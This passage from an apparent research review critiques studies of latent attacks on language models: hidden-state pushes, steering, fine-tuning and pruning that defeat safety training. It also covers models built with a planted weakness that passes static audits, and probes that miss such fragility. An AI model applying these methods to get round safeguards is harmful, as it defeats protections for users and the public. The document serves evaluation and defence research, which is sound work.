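A random push tests only one of a vast number of possible directions. Gu and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with three random seeds, which determine the random vectors drawn. The any-layer rate for the Instruct version stayed between 92% and 98%, but its worst-layer rate was 42%, 56% or 65%, depending on the seed.

The seed can even reverse a comparison. With seed 42, the worst-layer rate was 66% for the base version and 42% for the Instruct version, so safety training seemed to help. With seed 48, the rates were 55% and 65%. Gu and colleagues respond by fixing the seed at 42 for their main experiments, which makes the results reproducible but not necessarily representative. Seed 42 also gave the Instruct version its lowest worst-layer rate. Averaging over many seeds and reporting the spread would be more informative.

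They also tested a variant that chooses the direction of the push using the model's gradients, which measure how a small change in the hidden state would affect the probability of a particular reply. They rescaled both kinds of push in the same way, so the random push can serve as a matched control. The table shows the worst-layer rates from this experiment, which differ slightly from those in the main one.

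| Model | Random direction | Gradient direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | 55% | 73% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 69% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 82% |

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gradient doubled the worst-layer rate, while the any-layer rate rose only from 96% to 99%. An evaluator who looked only at the any-layer rate would miss most of the effect of direction. The worst-layer rate also depended on the target. It was 49% in the same model when Gu and colleagues computed the gradient for a refusal instead of a harmful opening.

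Gu and colleagues argue that safety training leaves models especially sensitive in certain directions. As evidence, they plot the NLL of the original reply along a random direction and a gradient direction, and report that it changes about three times as fast along the gradient direction. In the 2025 version of their paper, this plot uses 20 samples from Llama-3.2-3B-Base, which has had no safety training. The plot therefore supports the claim that direction matters, but it cannot show that safety training is the cause.

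### Does the weakest layer move?

If one layer were always the weakest, developers could concentrate their defences there. To test this, Gu and colleagues trained six models to give their original safe replies despite random pushes at layers where earlier pushes had succeeded. They then blended each trained model's weights with the original weights to preserve its general abilities.

The worst-layer rate fell in all six models, but by different amounts. It went from 60% to 28% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and only from 35% to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One reason may be the blending, which kept half of the training's change to the weights in the 3B model but a tenth in the 8B model. Success rates fell across most of the network, including at layers the training had not targeted.

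The weakest layer changed in every model after this training. In Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, it moved from layer 14 to layer 19. Gu and colleagues conclude that fragility has no fixed location. But in a separate test of the same model before this training, they had already found that layer 19 was the weakest. Two measurements of a model before this training can therefore differ as much as measurements taken before and after it. The two analyses disagreed in this way for three of the four models they had in common, perhaps partly because they used different sets of requests.

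In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weakest layer and the layers next to it all had a rate of 35% before training, so the choice of weakest layer is nearly arbitrary. Some of the weakest layer's apparent movement is probably noise. To separate real movement from noise, researchers would need to measure the untrained model several times and see how much the weakest layer varies. Even if the movement is all noise, an evaluator who tests only the layer that was weakest last time could miss a weakness elsewhere.

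### Is the push small?

Gu and colleagues describe their pushes as "minor internal perturbations". But the rescaling makes each push as long as the hidden state itself. Any vector of $d$ numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ has the squared length

$$\|h\|^2 = d\,(\mu^2 + \sigma^2).$$

The push has the same $d$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as the hidden state, so it has the same length. For example, the hidden state (3, −1, −3, 1) and the push (1, 3, −1, −3) both have a mean of 0 and a length of 4.47. Adding them gives (4, 2, −4, −2), which is 41% longer than the hidden state and points 45° away from it. In thousands of dimensions, a random push is almost always nearly perpendicular to the hidden state, so a push of this size will usually turn it by about 45°.

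We can also state the size of a push as an angle. A perpendicular push $r$ times as long as the hidden state turns it by $\arctan r$, so the 6% budget that Jiang and colleagues used in one of their tests allows a turn of about 3°. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) used angles to study how models respond to disturbances. They found that hidden states from real text lie in regions they call basins, and that later layers tend to draw artificial hidden states towards these basins. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, hidden states from refusals and from compliant replies lay in different basins along the refusal direction.

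If the layers work this way, the effect of a push may not be proportional to its length. The model may correct a short push almost completely, while a slightly longer one moves the hidden state into another basin. In that case, we could not infer the effect of a 10% push from the effect of a 100% push.

The work on basins also casts doubt on a claim by Gu and colleagues that rescaling keeps the disturbance within the model's natural range. Finlayson and colleagues generated artificial hidden states with the same averages and correlations as real ones, which is a much closer match than rescaling provides. At the best layers, they could still tell the two apart very well by how much each vector lengthened as it passed through the model. Matching the mean and standard deviation therefore does not make a hidden state natural, although a pushed hidden state may look more natural than an artificial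 one because it still contains the original.

### What a budget should include

In the 2025 version, Gu and colleagues present the fixed size of the push as an advantage because evaluators don't have to tune it. But the success rates cover only that size, so they don't show whether a push half as long would work almost as well or hardly at all.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, varied the size of the push from 0.25 to 2 times the average length of a hidden state at the layer. They first tested 1,000 random directions at the middle layer on a single harmful request. In Llama-3.1-8B, 18% of the directions produced a harmful reply at twice the average length. In Falcon3-7B, the rate peaked at 3% at 0.75 times the average length, then fell because stronger pushes produced nonsense, which the judge counted as safe. A low success rate under a very large push can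 therefore mean that the model has stopped producing coherent text.

To guard against this, Korznikov and colleagues also measured accuracy on the MMLU exam questions. With a push 0.75 times the average length, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by less than 1%. They then tested pushes of that size, again in 1,000 random directions, on 100 harmful requests that the model had refused without a push. On average, 4.6% of the replies were harmful, ranging from 0.1% for requests about economic harm to 13% for fraud.

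They got the same average of 4.6% with 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that finds directions corresponding to recognisable concepts. Of those directions, 817 produced a harmful reply to at least one of the 100 requests. This figure is much larger than the average because each direction was tried on all 100 requests and needed only one harmful reply to count. The harmful directions had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, which suggests that a push can make a model comply without directly cancelling that direction.

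Published success rates for random pushes on the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B include 4.6%, 42% and 92%, although the pushes were fairly similar in relative size (0.75 and 1). The first figure is an average over many directions at one layer chosen in advance, the second comes from whichever of the 32 layers had the highest success rate, and the third counts a success at any layer. The studies also used different requests and judges and pushed on different tokens. Schwinn and colleagues warned in 2023 that even small differences in what an attacker may do, such as how many tokens they can change, can affect results considerably.

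| Study | Limit on the push | Where the push acts |
|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues (2023) | None | Input vectors of the prompt |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Separate length limit at each layer, chosen by trial | Four layers, prompt tokens |
| Gu and colleagues | Same length as the hidden state | One layer at a time, before each reply token |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 0.25 to 2 times the layer's average length | One layer, prompt and reply tokens |

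A useful budget states the length of the push relative to the hidden states at that layer, and how the evaluator measures that length. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, a limit of $\epsilon$ on each number allows a push up to 64 times as long as a limit of $\epsilon$ on the whole vector. The budget also needs to state which layers and tokens receive a push, how many directions and layers the evaluator tries per request, whether the directions are random or optimised, and how long the replies are. When Gu and colleagues let models write 100 tokens instead of 20, success rates rose, either because the repeated pushes accumulated or because the judge had more text in which to find harm.

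Even when two studies match on all of these points, testing a single push size can give a misleading ranking. Suppose model A gives harmful replies to 2% of requests under a 10% push and 90% under a 100% push, while model B gives them to 20% under the smaller push and 50% under the larger one. Model A is then safer under the smaller push, but less safe under the larger one. Testing several sizes would reveal where the ranking changes and how large a push must be before, say, half of the requests get harmful replies. Neither figure would show whether any prompt could move the hidden states in the same way.

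## Can a model pass every observational test and still be fragile?

Models that refuse the same requests can differ greatly in how large a push it takes to make them comply. A static audit is any test that observes a model's replies or hidden states without disturbing the model. Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for weakness that shows up only when someone disturbs the model, so static audits miss it.

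Jiang and colleagues deliberately built models with an audit gap to find out how large the gap can be. One such model is enough to refute the claim that every model passing the static audits is robust, but it does not show how often developers produce such models by accident.

### Models with a planted weakness

A dissociated model refuses harmful requests in ordinary use but complies when someone adds a particular vector to its hidden states at a middle layer. The vector is 6% as long as an average hidden state there and points from the original model's hidden states towards those of a harmful version. Training also moved the dissociated model's hidden states in the middle layers towards the harmful version's, while keeping its replies close to the original's.

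Jiang and colleagues started from three small open-weight chat models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They compared three versions of each: the safe base, the dissociated version, and a harmful version trained on harmful replies. They applied the same interventions to all three versions. The base shows how much an intervention affects an ordinary safe model, and the harmful version shows how high compliance can go. For the pushes on hidden states, they also used random vectors of matching size.

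The planted weakness was strong. Adding the vector raised the dissociated models' compliance with harmful requests by 92 percentage points for Gemma, 91 for Llama and about 80 for Qwen.

### What the static audits found

In the first static audit, the researchers examined the models' replies. The dissociated models complied with direct requests for something harmful no more often than their bases did. The shares of harmless requests they answered and wrongly refused each changed by at most four percentage points. Their answers to seven factual questions stayed the same.

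Fixed jailbreak prompts gave mixed results. They worked more often on the dissociated Llama than on its base, but less often on the dissociated Gemma than on its base. Jiang and colleagues conclude that dissociation has no consistent effect on behaviour, which is fair across the three models. But someone who audited only the Llama pair would have seen a difference in the right direction, so it is a slight overstatement to say that both versions got the same result on every static audit.

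The second audit used a probe trained on the base model to tell refusing replies from complying ones by their middle-layer hidden states, averaged over the tokens of the reply. It separated the two kinds of reply almost perfectly in both the base and the dissociated models. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average scores for refusing and complying replies were 0.988 to 0.997 apart, and this gap differed by at most 0.002 between a base model and its dissociated version.

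This probe accurately detects whether a reply is a refusal, but that is an easy test to pass. A model can represent the difference between refusing and complying very clearly and still be easy to push from one to the other.

A probe that reads the prompt instead can have the same limitation, depending on what it is trained to predict. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. Some probes predicted whether the request was harmful, and others whether the reply would be unsafe. When a user asked Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the model refused. The harmful-request probe had given a score of 0.998 and the unsafe-reply probe 0.069, so both predictions were correct.

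The reply probe was also accurate in general. Given one prompt that led to an unsafe reply and one that led to a safe reply, it scored the first higher 98% of the time, and 97% of the time when both requests were harmful. But we can learn no more about a model's fragility from a perfect prediction of its ordinary reply than from the reply itself. Such a probe would correctly predict that a dissociated model will refuse, but not how easily the refusal could be reversed. Li and colleagues also found that an attacker who could alter the hidden states reversed the rankings of an older set of probes in all ten configurations they tested.

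### What the interventions found

The main intervention was a latent attack at a middle layer. For each request, an optimiser took ten steps to make the opening "Sure, here is" more likely. Under this attack, the dissociated models gave harmful replies to 54–86% of requests and the bases to 3–48%. Random vectors within the same budget produced harmful replies to at most 12% of requests.

The attack succeeded on 48% of requests for the Qwen base, the highest rate among the three bases, and on 82% for its dissociated version. Nobody had planted a weakness in the Qwen base. It complied with more plain requests than the other two bases, but a small optimised push still raised its compliance a good deal.

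Steering uses the same vector for every request, which makes it a simpler test. Jiang and colleagues tried it at each layer on 24 harmful requests. The table gives the highest compliance rate at any layer for a push of 6%. It also gives the results of fine-tuning, which are explained below.

| Test | Version | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: compliance at the best layer | Base | 0% | 8% | 21% |
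| | Dissociated | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning on familiar data: steps to 80% compliance | Base | 10 | 16.7 | 25 |
| | Dissociated | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning on new data: steps to 80% compliance | Base | 20 | 11.7 | 18.3 |
| | Dissociated | 13.3 | 5 | 5 |

Picking the best layer inflates a model's rate, but the bases' rates were also taken at their best layers. Random vectors had no effect on the dissociated Gemma and Llama models, even at 24% of the length of a hidden state. In Qwen, random vectors of up to 12% of that length produced compliance on at most 12% of requests, but those at 24% produced it on 92%. Direction therefore mattered in all three models, although a large enough random vector also worked in Qwen.

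For the fine-tuning test, the researchers trained each model on harmful replies, four examples per step, and tested it every five steps on 60 harmful requests. Enough of this training makes any small open-weight model comply, so they measured how soon compliance reached 80%. When the fine-tuning data came from the same source as the harmful version's training data, the dissociated models reached 80% at the first check in every run, after only 20 examples. The figures are averages over three runs.

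The last intervention was activation patching. While the base model read a harmful request, the researchers replaced its hidden states at one middle layer with the dissociated model's hidden states for the same request. The base model's own later layers then produced the reply. Across 60 requests, compliance rose from 0% to 17% for Gemma, from 2% to 55% for Llama and from 13% to 43% for Qwen. Nearly all the replies were coherent by a simple rule-based check. When the researchers copied in the harmful version's hidden states instead, compliance was 43%, 52% and 77%, respectively.

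This result helps explain how a dissociated model works. It refuses a request in ordinary use, but its middle-layer hidden states for that request can make the base model comply. The dissociated model's later layers must therefore turn those states back into a refusal, which the base model's later layers often fail to do.

### The Latent Vulnerability Score

A success rate under a latent attack depends on the chosen budget. The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) is an attempt by Jiang and colleagues to measure damage relative to the size of the push. A separate model rates how harmless each reply is, with higher ratings for safer replies. Let $S(y)$ be the rating of the ordinary reply and $S(y')$ the rating of the reply after a vector $\delta$ is added at layer $\ell$. For one request $x$,

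$$\mathrm{LVS}_\ell(x, \delta) = \frac{\max\big(S(y) - S(y'),\, 0\big)}{\ln(1 + \|\delta\|_2) + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is one millionth and only prevents division by zero. If the push has a length of 3 and lowers the rating by 2, the score is $2/\ln 4$, or about 1.44. The score for a layer is the median over all requests.

A model that is already harmful can have an LVS close to zero, because its ordinary replies are rated so low that a push can't lower the ratings much further. A low LVS can therefore mean either that a model is robustly safe or that it was never safe, and only its ordinary compliance rate shows which. In an earlier version of the study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an LVS of 3.48 at a middle layer, while a variant with its refusals removed scored 1.10 and Dolphin, a variant trained to comply, scored 0.35. Ranking the three models' safety by these scores would put them in the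 wrong order.

The denominator causes a different problem. For short pushes, the logarithm is roughly equal to the length, so the score becomes very large. A drop of 2 from a push of length 0.1 gives a score of about 21. For long pushes, the logarithm grows slowly, so raising the length from 3 to 30 lowers the score for the same drop only from 1.44 to 0.58. The budget is a fraction of the size of the numbers in the hidden states, and that size varies between layers and models.

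At the layer where tokens first become vectors, the dissociated Llama scored 25.4 and the dissociated Qwen 20.5, while Gemma stayed below 1. Jiang and colleagues attribute this spread to the scale of the vectors. They advise against comparing score sizes between models and instead compare each dissociated model with its own base.

At the layer with the planted weakness, the dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as their bases. The dissociated Llama scored 0.71 and its base 0.23, while the dissociated Qwen scored 0.22 and its base 0.08. The Qwen difference is uncertain. When the researchers compared the two Qwen versions request by request, the typical difference was 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.22. The intervals for Gemma and Llama excluded zero.

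The LVS can also miss failures that occur in only a minority of replies. At Qwen's last layer it was exactly 0, although the judge counted 25% of the replies as harmful. The researchers describe this as a disagreement between the judge and the model that rates harmlessness. Another possible reason is that the LVS uses a median, which is zero whenever fewer than half of the requests get worse replies.

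### Tests aimed at a known weakness

The dissociated models learned to comply when pushed at a particular layer, in a particular direction and by a particular amount. Steering them at that layer with a 6% push along the harmful direction essentially repeats a condition from their training. The high compliance rates under steering confirm that the training worked, but they are weak evidence that an auditor could use steering to find a weakness without already knowing where it is.

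Jiang and colleagues have two replies. First, their latent attack isn't given the direction. It searches for any vectors that make "Sure, here is" more likely, and it still separated the dissociated models from their bases. This answers the objection about direction but only partly answers the one about location, because the main results come from the middle layers, where the weakness was.

The second reply is that the dissociated models also broke sooner under fine-tuning, which isn't tied to a layer or a direction. The researchers fine-tuned them on harmful data that had played no part in building them. Before this training, the dissociated models complied with fewer of the test requests than their bases did, so they didn't break sooner because they were already more compliant. The difference is clear for Llama and Qwen. For Gemma, the averages and spreads imply that the dissociated version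 needed 10 to 15 steps to break and the base needed 15 to 25, so the ranges meet at 15.

Even this test depends partly on how the models were built. Each dissociated model had already learned to give harmful replies whenever its hidden states shifted by a fixed vector. Further training on any harmful data may only need to produce that shift, which could take very few steps. A safe model that was fragile for some other reason might not break so quickly.

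This limits what the study shows about finding fragility in a model of unknown origin, though it doesn't weaken the claim that a model can pass the static audits and still be fragile. In the dissociated Gemma, the 6% steering push worked only at layer 13, so an auditor who steered at layer 10 or 16 would have found nothing. Testing all 26 layers would include the right one, but with that many tests, chance successes and judge errors would be more likely.

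Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to any chosen direction, so the random controls can show that the chosen direction works better than unrelated ones, but not that it is unique. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared directions in Qwen3-14B against a vector meant to make the model stick to the truth instead of agreeing with the user. Random directions had on average 26.5% of the vector's effect, while directions with a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3 had 73%.

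Luo and colleagues also argue that pushes of equal length don't necessarily have equal effects, because a model may be much more sensitive to one direction than to another. They instead adjusted each push until it changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Jiang and colleagues matched only length, so some of the difference between their optimised and random vectors could come from general disruption. Jiang and colleagues' comparison with the base models is better evidence, because the same steering procedure that made the dissociated Gemma comply with 23 of 24 requests had no effect on the Gemma base.

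### Is the problem outputs or passivity?

Two of the study's results point to a different conclusion from its title, which presents behavioural evaluation as the problem and so suggests that auditors should look at hidden states instead of replies.

Jiang and colleagues used an optimised prompt attack, which searches for an effective prompt suffix, on the two Llama versions. It succeeded on 52% of requests to the dissociated version and 16% of requests to the base. The attack changes only the prompt, and the researchers scored it from the replies, so an output test can expose a dissociated model if the test adapts to that model. They ran the attack only on Llama, where fixed jailbreaks had also succeeded more often on the dissociated version, so it might not have distinguished the dissociated model from the base in the other two pairs.

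The other result comes from hidden states that neither static audit examined. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token for each of 24 harmful requests and placed it on a line from the base model's average (0) to the harmful version's average (1).

| Dissociated model | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with the planted weakness | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Last layer | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
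| Last layer, after a push in the harmful direction | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Last layer, after a random push of the same length | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

By this measure, the dissociated models were almost indistinguishable from the harmful versions in the middle of the network, even on requests they later refused. Their hidden states moved back towards the base model's only in the last few layers, and the harmful push largely prevented that return in Llama and Qwen. The same push moved the base models to no more than 0.05. The dissociated models' middle-layer states were close to the harmful versions' partly because training pulled them there. But the first two rows of the table come from ordinary runs, so a static diagnostic applied at the right token could have shown a warning sign.

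Jiang and colleagues object that a static auditor couldn't draw this line, because doing so requires fine-tuning a harmful version of the model. They are right about the line, but an auditor with access to the base model could still measure how far the suspect model's hidden states at that token had moved from the base model's, without needing a harmful version. A large shift wouldn't prove that the model was fragile, but it would be a reason to look further.

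Some existing scores come close to doing this. The Refusal Alignment Score, for example, is also computed from last-token hidden states and could use the base model as its reference. For the Llama family, however, its developers used the later layers, where a dissociated model's states have moved part of the way back. Jiang and colleagues did not test the score on their models, so it is unclear whether it would detect the dissociation.

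A reply probe and a fixed list of prompts both missed the weakness, but an adaptive prompt search found signs of it in the one case where the researchers ran one. The result therefore counts against passive tests more than against output tests, and strictly it applies only to the passive tests in the study.

### Do released models have an audit gap?

Jiang and colleagues ran a smaller version of their audit on five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four are safety-trained, including RR, whose developers had hardened its hidden states against harmful use. The fifth is Dolphin. The researchers had no harmful versions of these models to define a direction, so they steered each model from its average hidden state on harmful prompts towards its average on harmless ones. The table gives the share of 60 harmful requests that received a harmful reply.

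| Model | No push | Latent attack | Random control | Steering at 6% | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama3-8B | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Among the safety-trained models, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a statistically significant difference. It complied with 16 requests under steering and 8 under the random vector, and all 8 were among the 16 (p = 0.008). However, the researchers made at least 16 such comparisons, and in a set of 16, a result this extreme would appear by chance up to about 12% of the time. The evidence was stronger with a 12% push, where the model complied with 11 more requests under steering than under the random vector (p = 0.001). Both comparisons used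 a single random vector, and an unlucky choice could exaggerate the difference.

None of the four surveyed models resembles the constructed ones, in which the latent attack worked on more than half of the requests. This is mildly reassuring about those four, but it doesn't establish that audit gaps are rare. Four models are a small sample, and the researchers tested only middle layers. The planted weakness in Gemma responded to steering at a single layer, so the survey could have missed a similar weakness in an untested layer. Even 0 out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

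Evidence from other studies suggests that ordinary training can unintentionally leave models open to internal attack. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) compares several ways of training a model to refuse. The version trained only on refusals, with no disturbance to its hidden states, fitted its training data best, but it was considerably easier to break with latent interventions than versions trained with a varied set of them.

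*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) reports a more striking example. It tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's hidden states while teaching it to refuse. The model complied with none of 572 harmful requests, even when the researchers forced its reply to begin with "Here", which made the ordinary version comply 93% of the time. When they steered its hidden states, it complied with 91% of the requests.

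This result is limited evidence of a large audit gap in a model that wasn't built to have one. Steering broke all seven models in the comparison, at rates of 91% to 100%, so the success rate at that strength is hardly useful for separating fragile models from robust ones. The comparison also has no random control, and the researchers counted successes by searching the replies for set phrases, which can count a useless reply as compliance.

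Both studies tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the results depended heavily on the test. Without a steering push, the model complied with 3% of requests in one study and 4% in the other. With a push, it complied with 8% in the survey and 99% in the experiment by Mishra and colleagues. The survey used a fixed push of 6%, while Mishra and colleagues chose the strength of their push to produce the intended change in behaviour. An audit gap is therefore meaningful only for a specified push and scoring method.

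An audit gap is a practical risk in itself for open-weight models, because anyone who can download the weights can steer or fine-tune the model directly. Users of a closed model can only send prompts. Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the hidden states that steering produces. Prompts up to a given length can produce only finitely many states in a continuous space, so a steered state will almost never match one of them. The researchers conclude that success under steering is not evidence that a prompt could do the same.

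The conclusion is sound, but the proof gives little indication of how likely such a prompt is. A hidden state that differs from a natural one by a billionth would also match no prompt exactly, yet it would lead to the same reply. A prompt could also cause the same harmful behaviour through quite different hidden states. The two examples here give conflicting evidence. The dissociated Llama was weaker than its base against both latent attacks and optimised prompts, while the model with latent adversarial training gave way to steering but resisted the one prompt attack that Mishra and colleagues tried on it.

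## Do internal measurements predict which attacks will succeed?

Outsiders can reach a closed model only through prompts, so an internal measurement is useful only if it predicts what prompts can make the model do.

One model can be easier to attack internally than another without being easier to attack through prompts. The earlier toy model has the hidden state (10, 1) and answers "yes" if the second number is positive. Suppose a rebuilt version stores the second number five times as large, giving (10, 5), and divides it by five in the output step. Both models give the same answer to every prompt, so they are equally vulnerable to prompt attacks. But a push about 10% as long as the hidden state can flip the original model's answer, while the rebuilt model needs a push of about 45%.

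Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, use a similar pair of networks to explain why attacks on hidden states rarely carry over from one model to another. Suppose that two networks have the same outputs, but one network's hidden states are a random rotation of the other's. If each hidden state has $H$ numbers, the best push for one network will have, on average, only about

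$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of its original effect on the other, and half the time the effect will be in the wrong direction. For $H = 4{,}096$, that is about 1.2%. In their experiments, input vectors optimised to jailbreak one language model mostly did nothing to others with hidden states of the same size. An evaluator therefore has to search for a new push in every model, and only experiments can show whether the results predict anything about prompts.

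### Rankings, ceilings and single prompts

An evaluator might want to predict which models will be most vulnerable to prompt attacks, the highest success rate any prompt attack could reach, or whether a particular prompt will work. A measurement can be good for one of these predictions and useless for the others.

Suppose the best prompt attack succeeds on 5% of requests for model A, 10% for B and 20% for C. If harmful fine-tuning makes all three comply with 95% of requests, that figure is a correct upper bound on the attack's success rates, but it doesn't rank the models. If a small latent perturbation makes them comply with 1%, 2% and 4% of requests respectively, the results rank the models correctly, but these rates are too low to be upper bounds. Neither test shows which requests the prompt attack will succeed on.

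### Tampering with 65 models

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) compares prompt attacks with internal ones on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All had undergone unlearning, which here means training meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The set includes eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods, plus one published model.

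The measure of an attack's success was how much it raised a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. This avoids judge error, but it measures recovered knowledge rather than whether a model stops refusing.

Three of the five prompt attacks search automatically for a string of tokens. Another has a second language model propose and improve a suffix, and the last is a handwritten prompt that presents the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. The six tampering attacks fall into two groups:

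- Two attacks change hidden states, by adding an optimised perturbation either to the vectors entering the first layer or to the hidden states at layer 5.
- Four attacks change weights. Pruning deletes the 15% of weights that matter least, and benign fine-tuning trains the model on Wikipedia text. The other two fine-tune the model on biology papers. One of these updates all the weights, and the other uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

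The table shows accuracy for the best checkpoint from each method. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give 25%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
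| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PullBack and proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |

TAR appears to resist tampering, but the TAR models often struggled to write fluent text, so their low scores may partly reflect general damage.

In one test, a single training step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step can hardly teach a model that much, so most of the hazardous knowledge must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning that taught the knowledge again, as training on biology papers could in principle do, would reveal little about whether prompts can uncover it.

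### Does fine-tuning give a reliable ceiling?

The stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. For a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that only its own staff on the project knew. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. These results are good evidence for the rule of thumb that fine-tuning does at least as well as prompt attacks, though both tests had exceptions.

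The success of tampering attacks can also be a very loose upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. For representation rerouting, the best prompt attack recovered 2 percentage points of accuracy, while the best tampering attack recovered 40. A developer of a closed model could not tell from the 40-point result whether a better prompt would recover 5 points or 35.

The ceiling also failed against a stronger kind of prompt attack. In a separate experiment on refusal, Che and colleagues tested nine published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight meant to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning succeeded more often than the best of the five original prompt attacks on all but the compliant model, but it generally did not beat Cascade, a proprietary attack that spreads its request over several messages. The comparison is uneven because the tampering attacks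 used only one message, but users of closed models can send several.

### Attacks on weights and attacks on hidden states

The gain under tampering can be a good ceiling on the gain under prompt attacks and still rank the methods poorly. In the table, RMU had the second-largest gain under prompt attacks but the second-smallest under tampering. Across the eight rows, the rank correlation between the two gains is only about 0.3.

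Individual tampering attacks were better predictors. Across the 65 models, Che and colleagues found that the two hidden-state attacks, pruning, and benign fine-tuning all tended to succeed more on models where the best of the five prompt attacks also succeeded more. The correlations were weaker for the held-out attack from the UK AI Security Institute, and only pruning and benign fine-tuning, which both change weights, kept a clear one. The study therefore gives little evidence that hidden-state attacks can predict the success of an unfamiliar prompt attack.

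The difference may arise partly because the five original prompt attacks were so similar. Their success rates had pairwise correlations of 0.78 to 0.97, so a measurement that predicted one would largely predict them all. Pruning and benign fine-tuning may predict a new attack's success better because they aren't aimed at hazardous knowledge, and so test whether the suppression of that knowledge survives a general disturbance. Che and colleagues did not test this explanation.

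They also used principal component analysis to look for shared patterns in the success of all 11 attacks. Three components explained 89% of the variation. They interpret this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. That may be true, but the five prompt attacks are similar enough to produce much of this result on their own.

### How much does tampering add to prompt tests?

An evaluator of a closed model will usually have some prompt results already, so Che and colleagues tested whether adding tampering results improves predictions of the worst-case prompt attack. They fitted linear regressions and tested them on models from an unlearning method they had left out of the fitting. When the regressions used four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among the four raised the correlation modestly, from $r = 0.77$ to $r = 0.83$. The appendix also reports modest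 gains of 0.05 to 0.1 in $R^2$, the share of variation explained.

Even this gain may be overstated because of how they chose the predictors. They compared the best set of four prompt attacks with the best set of four drawn from all the attacks. The five prompt attacks form only 5 possible sets of four, but adding the six tampering attacks raises the number to 330. Those 330 include the original 5, so the best result could not get worse and had many more chances to look better by luck.

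Che and colleagues argue that the test may instead understate the benefit, because a real new attack could differ more from known attacks than these prompt attacks differed from each other. Tampering results did not consistently help predict how well the average prompt attack would work.

Every model in the study descends from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and most are snapshots from the same eight training runs, so the 65 checkpoints provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. Che and colleagues therefore do not treat their p-values as formal tests.

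In the refusal experiment, tampering results did not reliably correlate with the success of the five prompt attacks. With only nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. Tampering results did correlate with the success of Cascade, but in a sample this small, one or two unusual models can create a correlation.

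### Do other models show the same pattern?

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Eight of their nine tampering attacks change the model's weights, and the ninth perturbs the vectors that enter the model. For each fine-tuning attack on each model, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on exam questions by no more than 10%. They used StrongREJECT to rate replies from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most harmful.

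Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Harmful fine-tuning thus gives many models a high maximum score, but the scores are too close together to rank the models well. Some of the differences reflect ability more than safety. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused at similar rates, but the smaller model's harmful replies were less specific and convincing.

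One defence in the study, contrastive representation learning, shows how a high ceiling can hide an improvement against prompts. When Hossain and colleagues tested their version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut GCG's success rate from 15% to 5%. On the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defended and undefended models both averaged 0.85 after malicious tampering, but averaged 0.26 and 0.35 respectively after benign fine-tuning. This fits Che and colleagues' finding that benign fine-tuning is better for ranking, although it is only one defence.

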